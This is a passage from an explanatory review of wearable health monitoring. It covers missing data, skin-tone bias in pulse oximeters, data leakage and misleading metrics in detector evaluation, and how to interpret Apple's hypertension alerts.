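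Finally, the software can report that no judgement is possible. This avoids an unsupported result, but someone then has to repeat the measurement or examine the recording. *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics*, a review of 12 smartwatch studies in children, found that 94.9% to 100% of the ECGs were generally clear enough to interpret. Yet in the studies that reported the figure, the automatic software classified 23% to 38% of recordings as inconclusive. If no specialist is available to read them, many interpretable recordings go unused.

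An app also has to show "no result" differently from "nothing found". Otherwise a person whose sensor has failed may believe they are well.

### Data that are missing for a reason

Gaps in the data do less harm if they occur at random. A flat battery on an ordinary day removes a little information about that day. But someone with a fever may take off an uncomfortable watch, or go to hospital without the charger. The data is then missing because the person is ill, which statisticians call "missing not at random".

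Suppose someone has a resting pulse of 60 on 90 healthy days and 75 on ten days of illness. They wear the watch on every healthy day but on only two of the sick days. Only 8% of the days are missing, but those are 80% of the days the detector was supposed to find. Filling the gaps with the person's average pulse would make the illness look milder.

Marking missing values can help a detector, because a gap may itself be a sign of illness. But if patients in one hospital remove the sensor when they feel worse, while those in another remove it when they feel well enough to shower, a detector trained in the first hospital will mistake gaps in the second for signs of illness.

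Wear time can also differ between groups. Cost, skin irritation, an employer's ban on watches or worries about privacy may lead some people to wear a device less. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies and found that few examined discomfort, anxiety or privacy.

Quality checks can widen such differences. Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs some of the light from a PPG sensor and may weaken the pulse wave. A check that requires a strong wave could reject more readings from people with darker skin, even if they wear the device as much as others do.

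### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Skin pigment can also bias pulse oximeter readings. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made red-light absorption, one of the two measurements an oximeter compares, less sensitive to changes in oxygen. A fall in oxygen therefore produced a smaller change in the oximeter's output.

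*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, summarises a New England Journal of Medicine study that increased concern about patients. When oximeters showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Because race is only a rough guide to skin tone, later researchers measured skin colour directly.

The largest such study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. The participants were 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, chosen to include many people with darker skin. Staff placed two oximeters on a patient's fingers, noted the readings and immediately took arterial blood for the reference measurement. This gave 11,018 pairs of readings. A spectrophotometer,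 which measures reflected light, recorded the skin colour on the back of the hand.

At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. This difference had a large effect near the limits that patients used at home. The health service told them to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower therefore needed emergency care, but a reading above 94% would not prompt them to seek any help. Depending on the oximeter model, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for these patients were above 94% for light skin, and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

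Results depended on the model as well as on skin tone. The best result for dark skin, 7.6%, was much better than the worst for light skin, 26.9%. But the models that missed fewer cases tended to read low for everyone, so they gave more false alarms. Darker skin reduced false alarms, and at high saturations, where all five models read too low, it could make the readings more accurate.

The usual measure of oximeter accuracy largely conceals the problem. It is the root mean square error, which combines the average error (the bias) with the random spread around it:

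A = √(bias² + spread²)

Suppose a pulse oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points for everyone, and a bias of 0 for light skin and 1.5 for dark skin. The root-mean-square error is then 2.5 for light skin and 2.9 for dark skin, and both meet the FDA's recommended limit of less than 3. But if the true saturation is 92% and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a reading above 94%, and so of a missed case, is 21% for light skin and 42% for dark skin.

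Intensive care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the bias, so the differences may be smaller at home. The results may also not apply to hospital oximeters, which Martin and colleagues did not test. They advise clinicians to give more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. A constant error does not affect a trend, although the pig experiment suggests that a real fall may look smaller than it is.

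Miller and colleagues found no link between skin tone and error that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against a bias, because they compared the wearables with hospital oximeters, which may have the same bias. Their participants were also healthy people, whose oxygen rarely falls to the levels where the bias does most harm.

The error can also affect a diagnosis. Sleep clinics often detect pauses in breathing from falls in blood oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the events visible in airflow recordings, this method detected about 20% fewer in Black participants than in white participants. A Black patient's sleep apnoea could therefore appear milder than it is.

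### The FDA's position on oximeters

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters calls for tests on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. The current international standard requires only ten people and has no skin-tone requirement. The FDA also proposes that the average error should differ between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 percentage points at oxygen saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points at saturations of 70% to 85%.

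Martin and colleagues think these limits may be too loose. The differences they measured were mostly within 1.5 points, yet they led to many more missed cases in patients with dark skin. A limit on missed cases at the saturations where patients seek help would address the harm more directly.

The guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA placed its completion among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year, which are published if resources permit. Manufacturers will not have to follow even the final version, and many seem to have ignored an earlier recommendation. The FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports that only 25% of the agency's oximeter clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

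The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page advises people at home to track their symptoms and not to rely on an oximeter alone.

### Differences between device models

Watch models vary widely in how accurately they measure heart rate, even though it is one of the simplest things they measure. *Accuracy of Optical Heart Rate Measurements for 10 Commercial Wearables* (Gielen, Van Oost and colleagues, 2026) compared nine watches and bands, plus one ring, with an ECG chest strap. Healthy adults rested, did stressful mental arithmetic, walked steadily, and then alternated 30 seconds of walking with 30 seconds of standing.

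The typical heart-rate error was 4.5 beats per minute for the Fitbit Charge 6 and 14.3 for the Fitbit Inspire 3, so brand is a poor indicator of accuracy. The Inspire 3 also read 14.4 beats per minute too low on average, enough to hide a fast heart rate. Stop-start walking increased the errors of several devices. Most earlier studies tested only steady exercise, which is easier to measure and less like daily life.

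In Gielen and colleagues' study, all ten devices had a higher typical error at 36°C than at 23°C, and the Inspire 3's rose from 9.6 to 20.8 beats per minute. The effect of temperature was not statistically significant, but with only ten people per device, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

The type of test can affect a watch's measured accuracy as much as the model of watch does. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Validity of Smartwatch-Derived Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, tested four watches on 62 healthy young men and found that most readings during treadmill exercise were within 10 beats per minute of the ECG. Gielen and colleagues also tested one of the four, the Garmin Vivosmart 5. About 95% of its errors fell between −6 and +7 beats per minute in Lee's study and between −16 and +25 in Gielen's. Lee and colleagues took readings 30 seconds after the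 men reached each exercise level, when their pulse had had time to settle, whereas Gielen and colleagues compared the whole stream, including periods when heart rate was changing.

The third-generation Oura ring had a typical error of 15% in tests by Gielen and colleagues. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) found an average error of 1.7% for the ring's nightly resting heart rate in sleeping adults. The ring may therefore suit a detector that tracks resting pulse from night to night but be a poor choice for one that looks for sudden changes during the day.

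Results from healthy volunteers may not carry over to patients. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a review of earlier reviews, covers research in which the Fitbit Blaze read too low in people with heart conditions and the Apple Watch 4 measured heart rate more accurately in people with AF than in people without it. A device can be more or less accurate in patients, so a developer has to test it on the patients who will use it.

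A change of device can also set off a false alert. Suppose a person's resting pulse has a mean of 60 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 3. If their new watch reads six beats per minute higher than the old one, an average day will be two standard deviations above the baseline. The software should record which device model produced each reading and start a new baseline when the device model changes.

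### What developers should report

Developers should report how many people and readings gave no result, because leaving them out can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 100 people with AF wear a watch. The software gets enough good data to classify 80 of them, and it flags 72. Its sensitivity is 90% among those 80 people but only 72% among all 100. Detector studies would do well to follow the FDA's recommendation for oximeter studies, which is to keep every participant and every planned pair of readings in the analysis, including missing and invalid ones, and to record why data is missing.

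Developers should report wear time in hours per day for each patient group, with separate figures for the days around an illness. An average of 20 hours a day is not reassuring if most of the missing hours fall in the week before patients go into hospital. Developers should also report what share of segments the software rejected, why, and how the share and reasons differ between rest and movement. If the software fills gaps, they should state the method, the longest gap it will fill and the share of the final data that is filled in.

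Studies should report accuracy separately for each device model and for groups defined by skin tone, age, sex and relevant illnesses, with the number of people and events behind each figure. Martin and colleagues recruited 903 patients, but only 16% of their blood samples showed a saturation of 92% or lower, and fewer than 2% showed one below 88%. Their estimates for the most severe cases were therefore imprecise.

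## Testing a detector on recorded data

Researchers usually test a detector on recordings for which they already know the right answer. The test should predict how well the detector will work on new patients, but many published tests give scores that are far too high. A common reason is data leakage, where the training or test data contains information that reveals the answer but will be absent in real use.

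A sound test follows this order:

1. Fix the reference standard. Write down what counts as a case, who decides, and what happens to recordings with no clear answer.
2. Divide the patients into training, validation and test groups before cutting their recordings into windows. All of a patient's data stays in one group.
3. Train the detector on the training patients only. This includes any step that learns from data, such as calculating the average used to scale a signal.
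4. Choose the threshold on the validation patients, and settle any other choices there too.
5. Run the finished detector once on the test patients.
6. Test it again at another hospital or clinic, and on another device, without adjusting anything.

The first step can be difficult even with a clear definition. In *Prediction of Myasthenia Gravis Worsening*, Stein, Sun and colleagues (2025) monitored 30 people at home who had myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes fluctuating muscle weakness. They counted a deterioration if a patient's examination score worsened by at least three points, the disease put the patient in hospital, or the patient reported a flare-up. Patients reported flare-ups at the end of the 12-week study, and the researchers reconstructed the dates partly from old chat messages. If a date is off by several days, a correct alert may count as a false one.

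### Overlapping windows

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cut their recordings into ten-second windows taken every five seconds. The first window covers seconds 0 to 10, the second 5 to 15 and the third 10 to 20. The share of samples that neighbouring windows have in common is

overlap = (L − s) / L

where L is the window length and s is the step between windows. Here it is (10 − 5) / 10, or 50%.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. If these windows were instead split at random, with 80% in the training set, about 64% of the test windows (0.8 × 0.8) would have both neighbours in the training set, and those two neighbours together contain every sample in the test window. Only 4% would have neither neighbour there. A detector could then score well by memorizing its training data.

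*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured how much random-split results depend on the overlap between windows. When the researchers took a window every 100 samples instead of every two, precision fell by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. A longer step also leaves fewer windows for training, so leakage may not explain the whole fall. They now state the overlap beside every random-split result and treat it only as an upper bound. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable monitoring, recommends splitting by person, session or time before cutting the windows.

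Overlapping windows also make a test look larger than it is, even if no patient is in both groups. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied classifiers that recognise activities from phone and body-worn accelerometers. Overlapping the windows by 75% gave them nearly four times as many test windows but less than twice as much information.

Shi and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two equally good classifiers. A standard statistical test should wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time, but it did so 16.9% of the time when it treated overlapping windows as independent. The error rate reached 72.4% when the test was used to judge which classifier would work better on new people. Comparing one average per person reduced it to 5.5%. The number of patients therefore matters much more than the number of windows for a claim about new patients.

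### Splitting by patient

Removing the overlap does not stop leakage, because a classifier can still recognise the patient. In *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018), a model identified with 95% accuracy which of 23 patients a 16-second stretch of ECG came from. Such a classifier may simply repeat the diagnosis it learned for that patient.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, found the same problem in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They used non-overlapping two-second segments from 33 people with depression and 30 without. Their classifier looked better at detecting depression when segments from the same person were in both the training and test data, partly because it could recognise the person instead of the illness.

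This mistake is common. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 studies that tried to identify a disorder from EEG, and only 17 had clearly avoided it.

Heartbeat classifiers show how large the effect can be. Many researchers test them on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which holds 48 half-hour ECGs from 47 people. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports an older neural network's results under both kinds of split, and *HAT‐ECG* (Sharbaf Movassaghpour, Kargar and Bayani, 2026) does the same for its own classifier.

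| Classifier and measure | Split by beat | Split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Older network: early beats from the upper chambers detected | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Older network: fusion beats detected | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| HAT-ECG: all beats classified correctly | 99.91% | 90.81% |

A fusion beat is a blend of a normal beat and one that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The older network seemed to find most of these when its training data included other beats from the same patients, but it found almost none in new patients.

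The HAT-ECG comparison is less exact, because the patient split used only 43 of the 48 recordings and did not fully separate patients. According to the database's documentation, recordings 201 and 202 come from the same man, but Sharbaf Movassaghpour and colleagues put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Splitting this database by patient also has a weakness. *A Detector for Premature Atrial and Ventricular Complexes* points out that, in the standard split, most of the abnormal beats on each side come from a single patient. The 9.7% may therefore depend heavily on one patient.

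The recordings that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used have no patient identifiers, so they can't be split by patient, and one patient could have recordings in both the training and test sets. Leakage can also come from a shared calculation. Stein and colleagues tested their model on one patient at a time after training it on the others, but the model compared each patient's signals with an average pattern from all patients, including the one being tested. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, although they think testing on left-out patients limited the effect.

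### Another hospital and another device

New patients from the same database still share the same equipment, staff and mix of illnesses. External validation tests the detector on data from somewhere else. The table shows the *DeepArrhythmia* classifier's scores on three ECG databases. Each score is roughly the share of heartbeats classified correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on MIT-BIH | Tested on INCART | Tested on VitalDB |
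|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| INCART | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| VitalDB | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The classifier trained on MIT-BIH did badly on INCART, but the one trained on INCART did well on MIT-BIH. A single external test can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is.

These databases differ in their recording devices, electrode positions, sampling rates and patients, so researchers cannot tell from the test which difference caused a drop in performance. They can isolate the effect of the device by recording the same patients with two devices at once. Even a detector that passes every such test may not improve anyone's health, and only a trial with patients can show whether it does.

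### Accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC

*DeepArrhythmia* also tested a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, which scored 0.88 on MIT-BIH after training on any of the other three databases. That score is weak evidence of external validity because about 88% of the beats in the test set were normal, and the classifier had mostly just labelled everything normal.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, has this problem whenever one answer is much more common than the other. In the wristband study of heart failure, for example, nearly every window came from a stable period.

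AUROC and AUPRC avoid this by measuring how well the detector ranks the windows. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen window with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 however rare the condition is.

AUPRC uses precision and recall, which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity. The software goes down the list of windows from the highest score to the lowest and, at each true case, calculates what share of the windows so far are true cases. The average of these shares is the usual estimate of AUPRC.

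AUROC and AUPRC can differ greatly when a condition is rare. Suppose one window in a set of 1,000 contains the condition, and ten healthy windows have higher scores. That window outranks 989 of the 999 healthy windows, so the AUROC is 0.99. But it ranks eleventh overall, so the AUPRC is 1/11, or 0.09. Anyone who checked the alerts in order of score would go through ten false ones first.

An AUPRC is hard to interpret without the share of positives in the test data, because random guessing gets an AUPRC roughly equal to that share. In Ugwuabonyi and Perkins's main test set, 54% of the windows contained simulated attacks, so an AUPRC of 0.54 would be no better than guessing. The same score would be far better than guessing if positives made up 1% of the windows.

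AUROC is also easier than AUPRC to inflate by repeating a test. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, gave random scores to 250 recordings that each contained one short anomaly. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of the recordings, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. When Lyu used AUPRC instead, the best of 41 came that close on only 8%. Researchers who try many versions of a detector on the test data and report the best one benefit from the same kind of luck, so the test data should be used only once.

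### Detecting COVID-19 from a cough

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from coughs and speech recorded on a phone. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) found 93 papers that reported evidence that this was possible, 44 of them with scores above 0.90.

They then ran a much larger test for the UK government, with 67,842 adults, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Participants recorded coughs, breaths and a spoken sentence at home. The reference standard was a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* explains that the participants came from the national testing programme and from a survey of infection in England. Coppock and colleagues removed recordings linked to a laboratory under investigation for unreliable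 results.

No participant was in both the training and test sets, but the first scores were still misleading because of how people had joined the study. Most people in the national testing programme took a test because they had symptoms, while the survey invited people at random. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the others. Predicting infection only from whether someone had symptoms would give an AUROC of 0.85 in this group. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting that someone sounded ill, without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

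The researchers therefore built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. They matched each infected person with an uninfected person by gender, age band, main symptoms and route into the study. The table gives the AUROC of their best-known type of model, an audio transformer.

| Recording | Random split | Standard test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
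| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |

The last two columns use the same trained model, so the drop between them comes from the choice of test participants. After matching, predictions from a single cough were only slightly better than guessing. Even that small advantage may come from differences the researchers did not measure, such as background noise, though their checks on this were inconclusive.

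Matching deliberately removes useful clues, so it does not show how well a classifier would work in practice. To estimate that, Coppock and colleagues built a test set that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A model using only reported symptoms and personal details such as age scored 0.757, and the audio model scored 0.733. Combining them gave 0.787, a small but statistically significant gain over the model without audio.

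On another research group's data, predictions from symptoms scored 0.81 and predictions from coughs scored 0.68. A short symptom questionnaire therefore worked better than a cough recording and was much simpler. Coppock and colleagues recommend that future studies report how much a classifier adds to existing methods.

### Windows, episodes and point adjustment

An episode of illness may fill one window or hundreds, so a detector's score can differ depending on whether windows or episodes are counted. Suppose someone has one episode of atrial fibrillation (AF) that fills 97 windows and three that fill one window each. A detector that catches only the longest episode finds 97% of the AF windows but 25% of the episodes. Scoring by window suits questions such as how much time the person spends in AF, while scoring by episode suits alerts, because one timely alert per episode may be enough.

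Episode scoring needs rules about how early an alert may come and how to count false alarms. Stein and colleagues counted a deterioration as detected if the model raised an alert in the week before it. The model detected 65% of deteriorations (95% confidence interval 48% to 83%) at one false alarm per patient per week, and 82% (60% to 100%) at two. The intervals are wide because there were so few patients.

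They also tested a model that raised alerts at random. It scored 0.59 on their version of AUROC, while the real model scored 0.85. Random alerts probably scored above the usual 0.5 because they had seven days to hit each deterioration. An episode-based score should therefore be reported with the score for random alerts under the same rules.

Point adjustment combines the two methods and can make a useless detector look good. If the detector flags any window in an episode, the software counts every window in that episode as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains the reasoning, which is that one alert may be enough for a timely response. But suppose a recording has 10,000 windows, including one episode of 100 windows, and a detector flags 100 windows at random. On average, one of them will fall in the episode, and a single hit is enough for all 100 of the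 episode's windows to count as detected.

| | Before point adjustment | After point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Episode windows counted as detected | 1 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| Precision | 1% | 50% |
| F1 score | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The adjustment counts one lucky hit 100 times but each false alarm only once. Counting the episode as one detection would be fairer. Recall would still be 100%, because the detector found the only episode, but precision would stay at 1%.

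According to Lyu, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. In Lyu's check on artificial data, random scores reached an F1 of 0.89. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter versions of point adjustment, which give credit only if the detector flags the episode early or flags a minimum share of it. Requiring a minimum share cut the F1 of random scores in Lyu's check to 0.28 or less.

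### Criticism of anomaly benchmarks

Many anomaly detectors used on health data were first tested on general benchmarks, which are shared data sets from sources such as websites and spacecraft. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that most of the recordings in several popular benchmarks had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the apparent progress in anomaly detection might be an illusion. *PaAno* (2026) gives examples of these problems, such as points labelled as anomalies that look the same as normal ones, and data sets with anomalies only at the end.

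Other researchers have responded by changing the tests. *PaAno* uses a newer benchmark, TSB-AD, with corrected labels, and drops point adjustment. Lyu found that under each of the newer scoring methods, a single run of random scores came close to the best real detector on at most 11% of the 250 recordings. This is good evidence that the worst scoring problem can be solved.

The data is harder to fix. Wu and Keogh released their own collection, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which Lyu used, but each recording in it has exactly one anomaly. *PaAno* lists this as an unrealistic assumption of existing benchmarks. A patient, by contrast, may have no episodes in a month or several in a day.

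*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) found that a trivial program that only checks each measurement separately for extreme values is still competitive with advanced neural networks on current benchmarks. It would miss unusual combinations of measurements, such as a heart rate of 140 in someone sitting still. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find illness.

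Röchner and colleagues propose separate tests for groups of similar applications. Medical data sets also need checking. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins audited one, WUSTL-EHMS-2020, for leakage.

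## Setting the threshold and reading an alert

A detector triggers an alert when its score crosses a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more illness but raises more false alarms. Apple's hypertension feature is a useful example because Apple has published detailed results.

### Apple's validation results

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults who had never been diagnosed with hypertension. For 30 days they wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure at home with an upper-arm cuff. The cuff readings were the reference standard. A person counted as having hypertension if their systolic pressure (the upper number) averaged at least 130 mm Hg or their diastolic pressure (the lower number) averaged at least 80.

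The main analysis covered the 1,863 people with enough usable data. The software flagged 241 of the 585 who had hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2% (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%). It left 1,179 of the 1,278 others unflagged, a specificity of 92.3% (90.6% to 93.7%).

| Blood pressure category | Average at home (mm Hg) | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
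| Elevated | 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 130 to 134, or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension | At least 135, or at least 85 | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

More than half of the 99 false alerts went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may also benefit from seeing a doctor. An alert counts as false for someone with an average of 129 but correct for someone with 130, although their risks are almost the same. The watch did better on the more dangerous cases, but it still missed nearly half of the people with stage 2 hypertension.

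The study had modest targets. According to the PMDA, Japan's regulator, the goals set in advance were 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so the feature could have missed more than two-thirds of cases and still passed. By the PMDA's counts, which differ slightly from Apple's, 15 people with hypertension and 68 without it had too little watch data. The analysis counted the 15 as missed cases, which lowered the sensitivity a little, and left the 68 out of the specificity calculation.

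Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* asks whether participants took their cuff readings on schedule and whether they could see the watch's notifications. The notifications are less of a concern, because the software produces its result only after 30 days, when the cuff readings were already complete. Poorly taken cuff readings could have put people in the wrong category, and the published results do not rule this out.

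Performance also varied by age. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, while specificity was 1.09 times as high. Apple found no clinically meaningful differences by sex, race or skin tone, but the evidence for Asian wearers is thin. In the PMDA's table, sensitivity in non-Asian participants was 1.42 times that in Asian participants, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35. The data are therefore consistent with equal sensitivity, but also with sensitivity in Asian wearers being less than half that in others.

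### From sensitivity to predictive value

A wearer who receives an alert wants to know its positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives this from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of wearers who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies Apple's results to 10,000 wearers at two different prevalences.

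| | Prevalence 29.5% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with hypertension | 2,950 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 1,215 | 412 |
| Missed cases | 1,735 | 588 |
| False alerts | 543 | 693 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 37% |
| Share of wearers without an alert who have hypertension | 21% | 7% |

Both columns describe the same detector. At the lower prevalence, it has fewer cases to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake, so most of its alerts are false.

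A predictive value is hard to interpret without the prevalence at which it was calculated. The FDA clearance summary reports a predictive value of 70.9% for Apple's hypertension feature, but at a prevalence of 31.4%, the share of participants with hypertension in Apple's study. Apple had recruited some participants because they were at risk.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts as evidence, separately from prevalence. For an alert, the ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or 0.412 / 0.077 = 5.35, so an alert is 5.35 times as likely in someone with hypertension as in someone without it. For no alert, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 0.588 / 0.923 = 0.64. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* describes an alert as moderate evidence for hypertension and the absence of one as weak evidence against it.

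Multiplying a person's initial odds of having the condition by the likelihood ratio gives their updated odds. In a group where 45% of people have undiagnosed hypertension, the initial odds are 45 to 55, or 0.82. An alert raises them to 0.82 × 5.35 = 4.4, a probability of 4.4 / 5.4, or 81%. If no alert comes, the odds fall to 0.82 × 0.64 = 0.52, a probability of 34%.

### Alerts across the US population

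Jordana Cohen and colleagues made this calculation for American adults in a research letter published in JAMA in February 2026. HealthDay's *Apple Watch may not identify all individuals with undiagnosed hypertension* reports that they took the prevalence from a national health survey covering 2017 to 2020. They included only people who could use the feature, which meant adults aged 22 or over who were not pregnant and had no known hypertension. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* gives the results by group.

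| Group | Chance of hypertension before using the feature | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible adults | About 30% | 69% | 21% |
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

A hypertension alert is slightly more likely to be wrong than right for a person under 30, and probably right for someone over 60. However, a third of people over 60 who receive no alert have hypertension.

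The calculation uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, although Apple found that both change with age. Older wearers are more likely to get an alert whether or not they have hypertension. For them, an alert is therefore probably weaker evidence of hypertension than the table indicates, and the absence of one is probably somewhat more reassuring, so both the 81% and the 34% are likely to be a little too high.

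Cohen and colleagues were most concerned about false reassurance. Someone who has worn the watch for a year without an alert may skip a blood pressure check. US guidelines recommend a check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. Apple warns users during setup that the feature will not notify everyone with hypertension, and the FDA's description of the feature's intended use includes a similar statement.

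The size of this effect could determine whether the feature leads to more diagnoses of hypertension than it delays. Suppose correct alerts lead to a diagnosis for half of the 1,215 people who receive them, and a tenth of the 1,735 people with missed hypertension skip a cuff check that would have found it. The feature would then lead to 608 diagnoses and delay 174. If a third of the people with missed hypertension skipped the check, it would delay 578, almost cancelling the gain. The JAMA analysis did not measure how often either outcome occurs.

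### The case for high specificity

Apple plotted sensitivity and specificity on its development data for each possible threshold, and chose one that prioritized specificity. Apple argues that the feature differs from a screening test because it runs in the background on a device people bought for other reasons, so even with modest sensitivity it finds people who were not looking for a diagnosis.

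Because so many people wear these watches, even a small drop in specificity would produce many more false alerts. At the prevalence in the JAMA analysis, lowering specificity by one percentage point would produce about 7,000 extra false alerts per million eligible wearers every 30 days. University of Utah Health estimates that 30 million people in the United States use an Apple Watch, though not all of them are eligible.

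The best threshold also depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed case does M times as much harm as a false alert, an alert is worth sending whenever the chance of illness is above

1 / (1 + M)

If a false alert and a missed case are equally harmful, the software should send an alert when the probability that the patient has the condition is above 50%. If a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alert, the threshold is 20%, so the software should send many more alerts.

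A false hypertension alert does fairly little harm. According to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the wearer is encouraged to take cuff readings for seven days and then consult a doctor. This takes time, causes some worry and may mean buying a cuff. A missed case leaves the wearer no worse off than without the watch, unless the lack of an alert leads them to skip a blood pressure check. Apple's preference for specificity is therefore reasonable if few people are falsely reassured, but becomes harder to defend as that number grows.

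Two detectors are easier to compare when both have the same specificity. In November 2026, Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* introduced a newer detector that also uses a watch's optical sensor and accelerometer. Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, reports a test on 196 people, with a cuff worn day and night as the reference standard. At a specificity of 90%, the watch had a sensitivity of 65.8%, compared with 55.3% for a standard blood pressure check in a doctor's office. These percentages correspond to 50 and 42 of the 76 people with hypertension, a difference of eight people.

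Google's detector also had a higher positive predictive value than Apple's, at 80.6%. Much of the gap comes from prevalence, because about 39% of the people in Google's study had hypertension. At a prevalence of 29.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 73%, slightly above Apple's 69%. The difference in sensitivity is larger, but the studies used different participants and reference standards, so it does not show how the two detectors would compare on the same people. Apple's figures may change. *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in August that the FDA was reviewing an upgrade to the feature.

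### Repeated checks

Apple's study gave each person one result after 30 days, but someone who keeps the feature on gets about 12 a year. If each result were independent, the chance that a person without hypertension would go a year without a false alert would be

0.923¹² = 0.38

The other 62% would receive at least one. On the same assumption, the chance of missing someone with hypertension 12 times in a row would be 0.588¹², or about 0.2%, so the watch would find almost every case within a year.

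Both results are unrealistic because errors for the same person are not independent from month to month. If the software misreads someone's pulse wave one month, it will probably misread it again the next, so the watch may repeatedly alert one healthy person and miss another person's hypertension all year.

Apple's results by blood pressure category show part of this effect. The monthly chance of a false alert was 4.7% for people with normal blood pressure and 17.2% for those with elevated blood pressure. If people stayed in the same category all year and their results were otherwise independent, 44% of the first group and 90% of the second would receive at least one false alert. The combined share of people without hypertension would be 55%, which is below 62%. Other lasting differences between people would reduce this share further. In the extreme case, where each person got the same result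 every month, it would be 7.7%. Only a study that follows the same wearers for a year can locate the true figure between these limits.

*Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* analysed ECGs that 3,820 older adults with hypertension in Japan recorded at home. Over three months, the device reported possible atrial fibrillation (AF) at least once in 1,700 of them (45%). Physicians who read the recordings confirmed AF in 220 of those 1,700 people (13%).

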